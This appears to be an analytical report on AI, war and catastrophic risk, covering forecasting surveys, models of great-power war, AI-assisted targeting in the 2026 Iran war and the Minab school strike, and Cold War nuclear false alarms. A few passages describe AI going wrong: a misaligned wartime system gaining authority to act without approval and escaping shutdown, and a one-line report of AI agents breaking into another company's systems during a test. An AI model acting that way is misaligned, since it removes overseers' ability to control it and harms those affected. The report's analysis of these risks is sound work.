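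These errors matter because the risk forecasts depended on expectations about progress. Hadshar reports that, in the survey after the tournament, participants also estimated the chance of extinction on the assumption that AI able to replace all human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. The starting figures differ from those in the table because not everyone answered. The superforecasters' low estimates therefore depended partly on an expectation of slow progress, which has so far proved wrong.

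It doesn't follow that the more worried group was right about the danger. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters with better short-run records were neither more nor less worried about extinction. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two very simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend.

The same institute now collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts, a survey described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The newest round on catastrophe, in May and June 2026, kept the 10% threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results for two scenarios. If AI progress by 2030 is slow, so that AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2%. If progress is rapid, so that AI can match or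 surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks, the figure is 10%. These figures are close to the 2.13% and 12% that superforecasters and AI specialists, respectively, gave in 2022. Much of the disagreement between those two groups may have been about which scenario to expect.

In the rapid scenario, the median expert gives a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributes about two-thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share is roughly 30%. The panel gave no separate figure for war. Subtracting the median for AI from the median for all causes, which is only roughly valid, leaves about five percentage points in the rapid scenario for war, pandemics and everything else.

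It is unclear what those five points include. Some panellists argued that AI is becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that one without it is hard to imagine. Others treated dangers other than AI as large and separate. When the institute asked about smaller disasters, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, panellists named autonomous or AI-assisted weapons among the likelier causes, so at least some of them were counting deaths in war as harm from AI.

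### How much weight the numbers can bear

Participants in the tournament disagreed widely about the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, which a median doesn't show. Their forecasts ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, according to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

The wording of a question can affect forecasts even more. When the organisers surveyed the public, people who gave odds ("one in so many") put the risk of extinction about six orders of magnitude lower than people who gave percentages. A member of the Forecasting Research Institute's staff, replying to comments on the announcement, expected a much weaker effect among experts and superforecasters, who are used to thinking about probabilities. That is plausible, but a small fraction of the effect seen in the public would be enough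 to reverse most of the comparisons in the table. The institute has also had trouble with wording in its newer panel. It revised *Introducing LEAP* after readers found that it had misreported a question that relied on predicting other people's judgements.

The makeup of the expert group may have raised its estimates. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. Just over half of the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas.

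In reciprocal scoring, the people who were best at guessing others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. This is weak evidence for the lower estimates, because the superforecasters owed their advantage at this task to guessing the views of other superforecasters, a small group who often talk to each other.

People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pandemics, so the tournament's estimates partly reflected general temperament. One person's comparison of two dangers is therefore somewhat more trustworthy than either number alone, but the difference between 4% and 2.13% is still not a sound basis for policy.

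### Ord's estimates and the trouble with separate rows

The best-known figures from a single person are those in Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. In 2020 Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six. Of this, unaligned AI accounted for one in ten, engineered pandemics for one in thirty and nuclear war for only one in a thousand. (An existential catastrophe need not involve extinction, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the tournament's.)

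On these figures, the risk from nuclear war is a hundredth of the risk from AI, but Ord also treats great-power war as a factor that raises other risks. Ord guessed that about a tenth of the total risk would disappear if the world could be sure that the great powers would not fight each other. A tenth of one in six is 1.7%, about seventeen times the figure for nuclear war. The extra danger comes from increases in the other risks on the list. Even if they never go to war, governments that expect one have reason to develop new weapons quickly and find it hard to cooperate against other threats.

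Listing war and AI as separate risks can hide the connection between them. To use invented numbers, suppose the chance that someone releases an AI system nobody can control is 2% if the great powers trust each other and 6% if they are close to war, and that both situations are equally likely. The overall chance is 4%. A forecaster would list all of it under AI and none under war, although ending the rivalry would reduce it to 2%.

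Adding up the rows can count a disaster twice if it needed both causes. It can also give too low a total, because it assumes that separate risks don't make each other worse. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) considers a set of harms from AI, such as disinformation, easier access to dangerous weapons and lost wages, and argues that together they could do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to study, and sets aside AI's benefits.

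### Clare's model of great-power war

In 2022 the researcher Stephen Clare tried to trace the links that such lists leave out. Clare's model describes how rivalry between the United States, China, India and Russia could lead to tension, then war, and then, through the war's aftermath, existential catastrophe.

Clare estimated a 35% chance of a serious direct conflict between great powers by 2100, and a 10% chance of one that kills more people than the Second World War. Clare gave no figures for tension short of war. Hostile governments cooperate less and invest more in dangerous weapons, but they also invest in defences, and Clare could not tell which effect is larger.

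Nuclear weapons contribute surprisingly little to the model's total. A large nuclear exchange would first have to cause a severe nuclear winter, which Clare thought had perhaps a 5% chance of happening, and civilisation would then have to fail to recover. More than 99% of the existential risk comes from new military technology, which has to pass through three steps:

| Step | Without a great-power war | With a great-power war |
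|---|---|---|
| Someone develops a transformative new weapon | over 50% | over 50% |
| Someone deploys it | 5–30% | 30–70% |
| It causes an existential catastrophe | 0.1–15% | 0.5–25% |

At the middle of each range, a war makes a catastrophe of this kind about five times as likely. War raises the risk mostly at the second step, because armed forces that are losing will use weapons they would otherwise leave in the laboratory. The middle of a range from 0.1% to 15% is a weak estimate, though, and Clare expected further research to change some of the figures by a factor of ten. The model also doesn't separate AI from other future weapons, so it cannot show how much of the danger from AI depends on war.

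The aftermath of a war adds little to the risk. Clare put the chance that a victorious power would permanently impose its values on the world at around one in 10,000, even if a war occurs, and the chance that a second disaster would wipe out a weakened humanity at about the same.

Clare put the overall chance of an existential disaster due to great-power war at 1% to 2% by 2100. Ord's estimate of 1.7% falls within that range, but Clare had read Ord, so the agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Several academics Clare consulted disliked the whole approach. They objected that it omits feedback loops, such as the way new weapons can make rivals more or less hostile. It also leaves out smaller states and regional wars, they said, even though the First World War began with a crisis in the Balkans.

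### Smaller wars

None of the 65 conflicts that Uppsala recorded for 2025 was a direct war between two great powers, so leaving out smaller wars means leaving out every war that is actually happening. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, try to fill this gap. They include civil wars, proxy wars and wars between a great power and a weaker state, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The usual view is that these matter much less than great-power war as a source of catastrophe. They set it against the possibility that the two are within a factor of ten of each other, and examine three hypotheses:

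1. Smaller wars make great-power war more likely.
2. Smaller wars increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism.
3. Smaller wars increase the expected harm from loss of control over advanced AI.

For the first hypothesis, they describe direct escalation with a formula:

P = *R*<sub>war</sub> × *R*<sub>inv</sub> × *R*<sub>esc</sub> × (1 − *R*<sub>de</sub>)

- *R*<sub>war</sub> is how often wars break out that could plausibly attract great powers, because of their location, resources, alliances or a long-standing rivalry.
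- *R*<sub>inv</sub> is the chance that great powers then back opposing sides, whether with weapons, advisers or troops.
- *R*<sub>esc</sub> is the chance that their involvement leads towards a direct confrontation between them.
- *R*<sub>de</sub> is the chance that diplomacy and restraint defuse the confrontation, so 1 − *R*<sub>de</sub> is the chance that they fail.

Kempkey and colleagues call the result the probability of great-power war given a smaller war, but because the first term is a frequency, it is the expected number of great-power wars in a given period. They don't supply numbers. In an invented example with 20 smaller wars in a decade, great powers back opposing sides in 30% of them, 10% of those lead towards a confrontation, and diplomacy defuses 95% of the confrontations. The result is 20 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.03 great-power wars per decade. If diplomacy defuses only 90%,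 the result doubles to 0.06. When diplomacy nearly always succeeds, a small decline in its success rate can greatly increase the expected number of great-power wars.

An obvious objection is that the Cold War's dozens of proxy wars led to no direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues reply that the pressure to escalate was high and that crisis management contained it, sometimes only narrowly. They cite a study of 58 cases in which great powers had promised to defend an ally, and the adversary escalated anyway in 41.4% of them. They also cite the many false alarms in American early-warning systems. This evidence supports their reading but doesn't prove it, since an adversary can attack an ally without starting a war between great powers. The Cold War record is too short to settle the matter. If there were 40 proxy wars, for example, the test applied earlier to AI and nuclear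 weapons would rule out only a chance of escalation above about 7% per war.

They worry that AI could weaken the things that kept the peace. Cold War leaders usually had hours to decide, and sponsors could keep their distance from what their proxies did. An autonomous weapon that hits a great power's ship by mistake, or a convincing fake video in the middle of a crisis, would give leaders less time and make it harder for sponsors to stay out. But AI might also improve early warning and communication. Kempkey and colleagues judge it "somewhat likely" that proxy wars will make great-power war more likely, though they concede that the increase may be small.

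A second formula covers slower damage. It multiplies the usual rate of crises between great powers by the chance that a crisis becomes a war, and then by an "instability effect". This effect is 1 if smaller wars don't change the risk of great-power war, and above 1 if they raise it. Weaker states add to instability when they change protectors, as military governments in the Sahel did when they expelled French forces and turned to Russia. Armies also add to it by testing AI-enabled weapons in places such as Ukraine, where rivals can watch and copy them.

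Kempkey and colleagues are almost certain that smaller wars speed up the development and spread of military AI, but much less sure that this makes great-power war more likely. Cheap drones have caused very heavy losses in massed armoured attacks in Ukraine, and if new weapons favour the defender, attacking becomes less attractive.

Kempkey and colleagues estimate the expected harm from terrorism by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the severity of a successful attack. War zones mainly affect the chance of success, because fighters learn skills there that manuals can't teach. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and cartel members later reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly attack drones. But the attacks had multiplied before those reports, and so far human skill has spread rather than AI. AI could also help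 people plan attacks without a teacher who might inform on them. Several plotters used it in 2025, but there is little sign that it made their attacks more effective. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that smaller wars are "likely or probable" to increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism.

That phrase comes from a scale that British intelligence analysts use, on which it means a 55% to 75% chance. The scale doesn't include "somewhat likely", the phrase Kempkey and colleagues often use for great-power war. They warn that their ratings show how confident they are that a quantity will rise, not by how much. A "highly likely" increase could be a tenth of a percent.

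Their warning also weakens their own verdict that the usual view is "poorly supported" on both great-power war and terrorism. The usual view holds that smaller wars matter much less, which could be true even if every effect they describe is real. They admit that they have not measured the ratio, and argue that those who hold the usual view must now defend it. That is reasonable, since nobody else seems to have measured it either, but the factor of ten remains untested.

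### War and the hasty use of AI

The third hypothesis matters most for whether AI and conflict are separate dangers. Kempkey and colleagues give no formula for it, because they think any numbers would be falsely precise. They argue that a commander who may lose a city next week has a reason to use an AI system before anyone has finished testing it. If making a system safe also makes it slower or less capable, war pushes people towards the less safe version. That version is more likely to be misaligned, meaning that its objectives don't match the limits its makers intended.

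A long war may then lead people to give the system more power. A government that has lost many of its officers and administrators could use AI to do their work and give it access to secret information, authority to issue orders and permission to act without approval. Each of these would make it easier for a misaligned system to do harm and leave fewer people able to notice.

War also makes it harder to respond to an AI failure. Inspectors may be unable to enter the area, and when several sides' AI systems interact, it may be unclear which one caused the failure. Even if everyone agreed on the cause, there might be no single authority able to shut the system down. Leaders who believe that the first side to use advanced AI will win have another reason to build it deep into their armed forces, where removing it later would be slow and expensive.

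Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative of their hypotheses and a priority for further work. There are good objections to each step of the argument. Soldiers depend on their equipment, so war could make them less willing to trust a system that might disobey. Future safety methods may reduce performance only slightly. AI could help tired officials instead of replacing them, and satellite images have made war zones easier to observe. It is also unclear how much war adds to the pressure that companies already face from competitors. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 did so during a test, with no war involved.

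The argument also depends on the fighters having AI that is capable enough to escape control. Most governments and armed groups in smaller wars don't build such systems, though they may get them as capable models become freely available. The great powers already have the strongest systems, and the argument isn't limited to small wars. It seems to apply more strongly to a great power that is fighting a major war or expects to.

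Parts of the hypothesis could be tested long before any loss of control. Military purchasing records would show whether armed forces cut back their testing of new software when a war begins or demand more of it.

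## The 2026 Iran war and AI-assisted targeting

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran from the air. Their opening strikes killed the country's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. American forces alone hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, using AI software to help find and rank them. The Uppsala figures for 2025 don't include the war, but it is the best case so far for studying how AI affects a war between states.

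### The decision to attack

The dispute behind the war was decades old. The United States and Israel wanted to keep Iran from building a nuclear weapon and to weaken its missile forces and the armed groups it backs in the region. Iran said its nuclear programme was peaceful. Israel had fought a 12-day war against Iran in June 2025, which the United States joined by bombing nuclear sites.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) recounts that President Donald Trump ordered the American attack in February. No public evidence shows that an AI system advised Trump or the Israeli government on whether to fight. The closest evidence is a Washington Post report, relayed by Responsible Statecraft, that AI software proposed hundreds of targets before the attack, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates. This is war planning, which armed forces do whether or not a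 leader ends up ordering a war.

### From sensor data to a strike

The software was the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google worked on it but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over. Maven is a decision-support system, which sorts information and recommends actions while a person formally decides.

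CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* and Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describe roughly this sequence:

1. The system takes in satellite images, drone video, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data. The version at Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models search the images for possible targets and draw a yellow box around each one.
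3. Analysts confirm or reject the labels.
4. The software puts everything on a single map. Commanders can ask for lists by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance.
5. For a chosen target, an algorithm compares the aircraft and weapons within reach by time, distance and fuel, and proposes the best options.
6. A user picks an option and orders the strike from the same screen.
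7. Damage reports come back into the system, which can produce a new target list within minutes.

Much of the gain comes from routine work such as collecting and moving data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, has said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Staff also had to move information by hand between eight or nine separate systems. In an exercise series in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. The soldiers in the exercises were not under fire, but the reduction in staff is still very large.

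Late in 2024 Palantir added Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. Accounts of its role in the war differ. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) calls it an add-on that helps other parts of the system work together and makes them easier to operate. Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) says it scans and summarises documents. A former Maven official quoted by CSIS describes a larger role for language models, in which they look for patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action.

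These accounts mostly fit together if Claude handled text and questions while older software found the objects and kept the lists. However, The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. This is probably loose wording, since 1,000 is about the number that American forces struck, and the Washington Post reported that Maven and Claude together proposed hundreds.

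People had to approve targets at several stages. In the process Defense One describes, intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a "no-strike" list of places such as schools. A specialist matches targets with weapons, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences, planners turn the database into a war plan, and an operations staff issues the orders. Maven shortens some of these stages without formally removing any. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, as saying that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons, and a dispute over that restriction led the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. But as CSIS describes it, Maven is not a fully autonomous weapon, because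 a person orders the strike.

### The pace of the bombing

The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. The first day was much heavier, with roughly 1,000. American forces announced a total of more than 2,000 after four days, which implies about 330 a day over the next three, and the average for the following five weeks was about the same. One would expect this pattern if planners had prepared much of the opening list before the war.

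The soundest comparison with earlier wars is Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026). Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, collected the figures that armed forces had announced for earlier campaigns:

| Campaign | Targets announced | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Israel in Iran, first four days, 2026 | about 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Israel in Gaza, from October 2023 | 11,000 in 23 days | 478 |
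| Israel in Iran, June 2025 | 900 in 12 days | 75 |
| United States in Yemen, 2025 | over 1,000 in 52 days | just under 20 |
| US-led coalition against Islamic State, from 2014 | just over 3,000 in six months | about 17 |

Only Israel's bombing of Lebanon in September 2024 came close. It hit 1,600 targets in the first 24 hours, then slowed to 280 a day later that week. All the figures come from the armed forces that did the bombing, which have reasons to inflate them. The Israeli half of the total for Iran in 2026 is also an estimate, because Airwars took Israel's announced 500 targets on the first day and assumed that the rate continued. Even allowing for large errors, the Iran campaign was much faster than the American campaigns in the table.

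CSIS describes the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but gives no baseline for the comparison. The American military's own claim was that it used about twice the firepower of the first day of the 2003 Iraq war. (Firepower and targets are different measures, so both claims could be true.)

It is hard to tell how much of the pace came from AI, and nobody has published an estimate of how many targets the United States would have hit without Maven. Israel's experience suggests that software can remove a bottleneck in finding targets. Before October 2023, according to the Israeli magazine +972, the Israeli air force ran out of targets of military value when it attacked 100 to 200 a day. An AI system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", then supplied new ones much faster. But hitting targets also requires aircraft, missiles and nearby bases, and in Iran two well-equipped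 air forces attacked together.

AI's speed was also useful for defense. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites the head of Air Force Special Operations Command as saying that AI had cut the time needed to send threat warnings to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

### The school in Minab

The deadliest reported strike of the war hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first morning. The school stood beside a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The news agency AP (2026) reconstructed the attack from satellite images, videos and interviews. After bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, the staff phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. Some children were still waiting when several munitions hit the compound, striking at least five buildings and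 causing the school to collapse.

Airwars later identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger and 26 staff members. It puts the full toll between 157 and 168. Iranian state media reported 168 soon after the strike, and Iranian officials at one point said at least 175. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor gave a figure of 156. The Airwars count is the best of these because it is based on a list of identified people.

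The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that, according to the preliminary findings of an American military inquiry, the United States had fired the missile and the cause was a targeting mistake. The school building had been part of the base until it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed that it later had public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets for the armed forces, still had it coded as a military building, and officers at Central Command used the agency's data to set the coordinates. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old data against recent satellite images, but the inquiry had not established why nobody did so in this case.

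At least one analyst flagged the change in 2019, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, but did so in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building more than once without correcting the record. Target vetting, a separate procedure for testing the intelligence behind a target, is optional, and it remains unclear whether Central Command used it.

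Cuts at the Pentagon may also have mattered. In 2022, Congress ordered the creation of an office to reduce civilian harm, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had since shrunk it. Wes Bryant, who used to work there, told AP that the cuts stopped its work on updating the no-strike lists, which people at the Pentagon already knew were out of date.

In September, a UN fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Minab and in a strike on a sports facility, and that Iran's authorities had committed crimes against humanity in a crackdown on protesters (AsiaOne, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). The mission concluded that American forces had aimed at the school building itself, and rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had hit it by accident (Anzalone,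 *UN Report*, 2026).

This is compatible with the American inquiry on the main facts, although it sounds like a contradiction. Officers could have aimed at exactly that building while believing it was part of the base. The crime the mission names is launching an indiscriminate attack, which is a different charge from knowingly attacking schoolchildren.

The American government has publicly accepted very little of this. Trump first blamed Iran, then said in June, "I don't think it was us". Cooper conceded in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In July The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had put off a related review of its intelligence. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

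### Did AI cause the strike?

Critics blamed AI within days. Much of the argument since has confused the claim that AI picked the school as a target with the claim that AI made the campaign so fast that people failed to check.

Most of the evidence suggests that AI did not pick the school. Investigators looked at whether AI models or other data-processing software were responsible, and officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. Albergotti's sources blame the people who build target lists years in advance. They say that the base was a fixed site on a list the United States had compiled over decades, and that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets.

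Albergotti concludes that the early speculation about AI was wrong. That is a little too firm, because the sources are former officers and unnamed people familiar with parts of the campaign, and much of what they describe is how such a target would normally get on the list. Klare gives software a larger role, reporting that Central Command's preliminary assessment found that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Klare still calls AI's role unclear. Both accounts could be right if Maven copied an old database entry into a new list. In that case, a human would have made the original mistake, and the software would have repeated it and given the target a new ranking.

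The claim about speed is more plausible. Defense One argues that Maven let the military produce targets faster than people could validate them. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, calculates that at about 500 targets a day, each would get just under three minutes of thought. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a single team works around the clock on one target at a time. If 50 teams shared the work and each worked 12 hours a day, each team would have ten targets and could spend 72 minutes on each. Nobody outside the military knows how many teams there were, so the three-minute figure can't be taken as a measurement of the time spent on each target.

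The record had been wrong for about a decade, and the analyst's note had gone unread for seven years, mostly before the Pentagon planned this war. More time in February would have helped only if the reviewers had used it to look at new images. According to Albergotti, they normally recheck targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. With more than 1,000 targets for the opening day, that check may well have been hurried, but no published document shows that it was.

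The United States has made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The resulting airstrike killed three people. Military planners had assumed the CIA had checked the site.

AI might have prevented the deaths in Minab. Computer vision can compare old and new satellite images and flag a new wall or a playground, and an ordinary internet search would have found the school. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces don't get such features because they rarely ask for them.

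### What speed does to human review

The general argument for worrying about faster targeting is stronger than the one based on Minab. People tend to accept a machine's recommendations (automation bias), and they have more reason to do so when the next recommendation is already waiting. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House fears that approval could become "a mere formality". There is some evidence of this from Gaza, where +972 reported that operators reviewed targets recommended by the Gospel very quickly. Responsible Statecraft adds that Israeli forces largely ignored a 10% false positive rate in Lavender, another system they used to identify alleged militants.

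More strikes also produce more errors, even when review is no worse than before. Suppose, as an invented example, that one target in 500 is really a civilian building. A campaign of 1,300 targets would include two or three such buildings, and a campaign of 13,000 would include 26. A force that strikes ten times as many targets has to cut its error rate to a tenth to keep the number of mistakes from growing. Arquilla says that air strikes hit nearly two dozen more schools and ten hospitals in the weeks after Minab. The error rate can't be calculated from these figures, because strikes on something nearby may have damaged the buildings, and the figures cover Israeli as well as American bombing.

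Lewis thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision. A military that never investigates its mistakes can't tell whether its software is making them more or less common. By this standard, the Pentagon's silence on Minab is a practical problem as well as a political one.

### Did fast targeting promise a quick victory?

More than nine months after the first strikes, the war has not ended. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding in June that was meant to end it, but ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported in late November that talks had stalled. The two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than at the start. The United States was blockading Iran's ports, while Iran claimed control of the Strait of Hormuz and was attacking ships there. Khamenei's son now leads Iran. In early December,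 according to CBS News' *Live Updates*, Iran insisted more firmly on its demands and Trump said that new Israeli strikes would "make sense".

Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, suggests that AI played a part in this. He told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and that the war had surprised them. A campaign that can hit 1,000 targets in a day looks like it will end soon, and a rising daily count of targets hit is easy to mistake for progress. Shashank Joshi of The Economist made a similar point in March, saying that the campaign had "operational excellence" but no clear mechanism connecting the targets to the aims of the war.

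Some of what happened fits this explanation. In January, Hegseth had promised American dominance through an "AI-first" strategy. After the first weeks, the administration repeatedly declared victory, and Cooper said the United States had met its military objectives in under 40 days. By July, the Iranian government was still in place, though Cooper was telling the White House, according to Axios, that American forces had mostly run out of listed targets in Iran.

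Cooper's claim has some basis, because the stated objective was to reduce Iran's ability to threaten the region, and destroying so many military sites must have done that to some degree. But attacks on tankers and American forces nine months later suggest the reduction fell well short of what a victory would require.

The counterargument is that people made the strategic mistake. Despite the title of O'Connor's article, the former officials in it say that the software largely worked as designed. Maven finds and ranks targets. It was never meant to predict whether striking them would make Iran's government give in, and Trump and his advisers didn't need software to recognize that this was the important question.

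History supports the reply. American commanders also ran short of targets in Korea and Afghanistan, and leaders expected too much of bombing long before AI. Arquilla, who is no defender of Maven, calls the war another failure of strategic air power and blames the US Air Force's old obsession with tempo. There is a more recent rival explanation too. American forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, earlier in 2026, and an easy success may have done more for Trump's confidence than any targeting software. (The Pentagon reportedly used Claude to plan that operation as well, so even this explanation is not entirely free of AI.)

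The mistake was human, but AI could still have contributed to it by amplifying an old overconfidence about air power. Feldstein's explanation is a reasonable hypothesis about this war, but confirming it would require evidence of what leaders believed before 28 February. Everything published so far concerns what they said in public or did afterwards.

### The four questions

Trump and the Israeli government made the decisive choice to attack. American officers approved the strike on Minab, using a record that others had failed to correct.

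The war would probably have happened without AI. The dispute was far older than Maven, and the United States began large air campaigns against Iraq in 1991 and 2003 without any such system. The bombing would probably have been slower without it, at least after the first day. It is harder to judge whether the school would still have been hit. It was next to a naval base, and Trump had made Iran's navy a top priority, so officers with paper maps might have made the same mistake. But a staff that could handle only 100 targets on the first day might have left out a minor building on the edge of a compound in Minab.

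AI changed how many targets a small staff could prepare and how quickly aircrews got warnings. It also created more opportunities for an old database error to cause deaths. AI was an amplifier in Iran, since none of the harm would have occurred without a human decision to go to war. It is unknown whether AI made that decision more likely.

There is good evidence about who ordered the war and that the missile was American, and fairly good evidence about the pace. The evidence on AI's role in Minab is poor, because most of what is public comes from unnamed officials describing an unpublished inquiry. Maven's logs could probably show how the school got onto the target list, if the Pentagon released them. To judge AI's effect on leaders' expectations, historians will need the briefings Trump received before the attack.

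## Nuclear crises, human error and AI advice

Advanced AI has played no known part in any nuclear crisis. The Cold War record therefore serves as a baseline, in which machines gave false warnings and tired officers had minutes to interpret them. Discussions of what AI might change usually cite two episodes.

### The submarine near Cuba

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American warships were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59. They dropped signalling depth charges, small explosives meant as a signal to surface. B-59 was out of contact with Moscow, and the Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2012), a research group at George Washington University, describes extreme heat and failing equipment aboard the Soviet submarines. Burr and Blanton (2002), in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*,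 report that four days later the US Navy forced another submarine to surface, unaware that it too had a nuclear torpedo.

Vadim Orlov, who served on B-59, later said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper, had the torpedo made ready and talked of sinking the American ships even if the crew died. In the translation of Orlov's account published by the National Security Archive, Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted two officers, Vasili Arkhipov and Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

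The popular version is more dramatic. Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*, a press report from a 2002 conference on the crisis, says only a third officer's intervention stopped an attack, and quotes the Archive's director as saying "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world". Orlov's account doesn't quite support this, since in it the captain calmed down and gave the order himself.

Arkhipov rejected the story altogether. His only known public account is a 1997 talk, translated as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*. According to the National Security Archive, he said that B-59 surfaced because its batteries were exhausted, and he saw the story of a near-launch as part of a plot to defame Soviet naval leaders. He said Savitsky was "blinded" and shocked when American aircraft harassed the surfaced submarine. Arkhipov had a reputation to protect, and Orlov was recalling events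 from decades earlier, so it is hard to say how close the torpedo came to being fired. But a crew in that condition had a nuclear weapon, and the sailors on the ships harassing it did not know this.

### False alarms

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when the satellite system reported American missiles. The World Economic Forum (2018) recounts that the screen showed five, but technicians could find nothing on radar or through telescopes. Petrov could not see why the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had fooled the satellites.

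Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. That may be too strong, because Petrov had no authority to launch and his superiors would also have had to believe the warning. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that a launch decision could not have rested on a single system, since radar and other sources had to confirm an attack. The Russian government had an obvious interest in saying so, but radar did not show an attack. Petrov stopped the error at the first step, so nobody knows what would have happened at later steps.

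American systems failed too. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that the pattern matched an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015), satellite data had failed to confirm the attack six minutes after the alarm. The confusion may have lasted longer, because a record published by the National Security Archive states that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way.

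The apparent cause was a routine test on an overloaded computer. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* traces other false warnings in this period to worn-out computer chips. Kimball (2019) counts three more malfunctions within months. In one, on 3 June 1980, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, woke to a call reporting 2,200 missiles. (The Archive places this call in November 1979, but the June date fits better with a note by an aide, William Odom, about that night's warning conference.) Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter the situation was "very serious".

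These alarms had mundane causes, and in 1979 and 1983 a second source of information helped to expose the error. But the four American alarms and Petrov's are too few to show that the checks work. The statistical test applied earlier to years without a disaster would rule out only a chance of war above 45% per alarm. The real chance was surely much lower, but the evidence for that comes from what people know about the radars, the procedures and the officers.

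### Language models in a simulated crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, a King's College London study published in February, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21.

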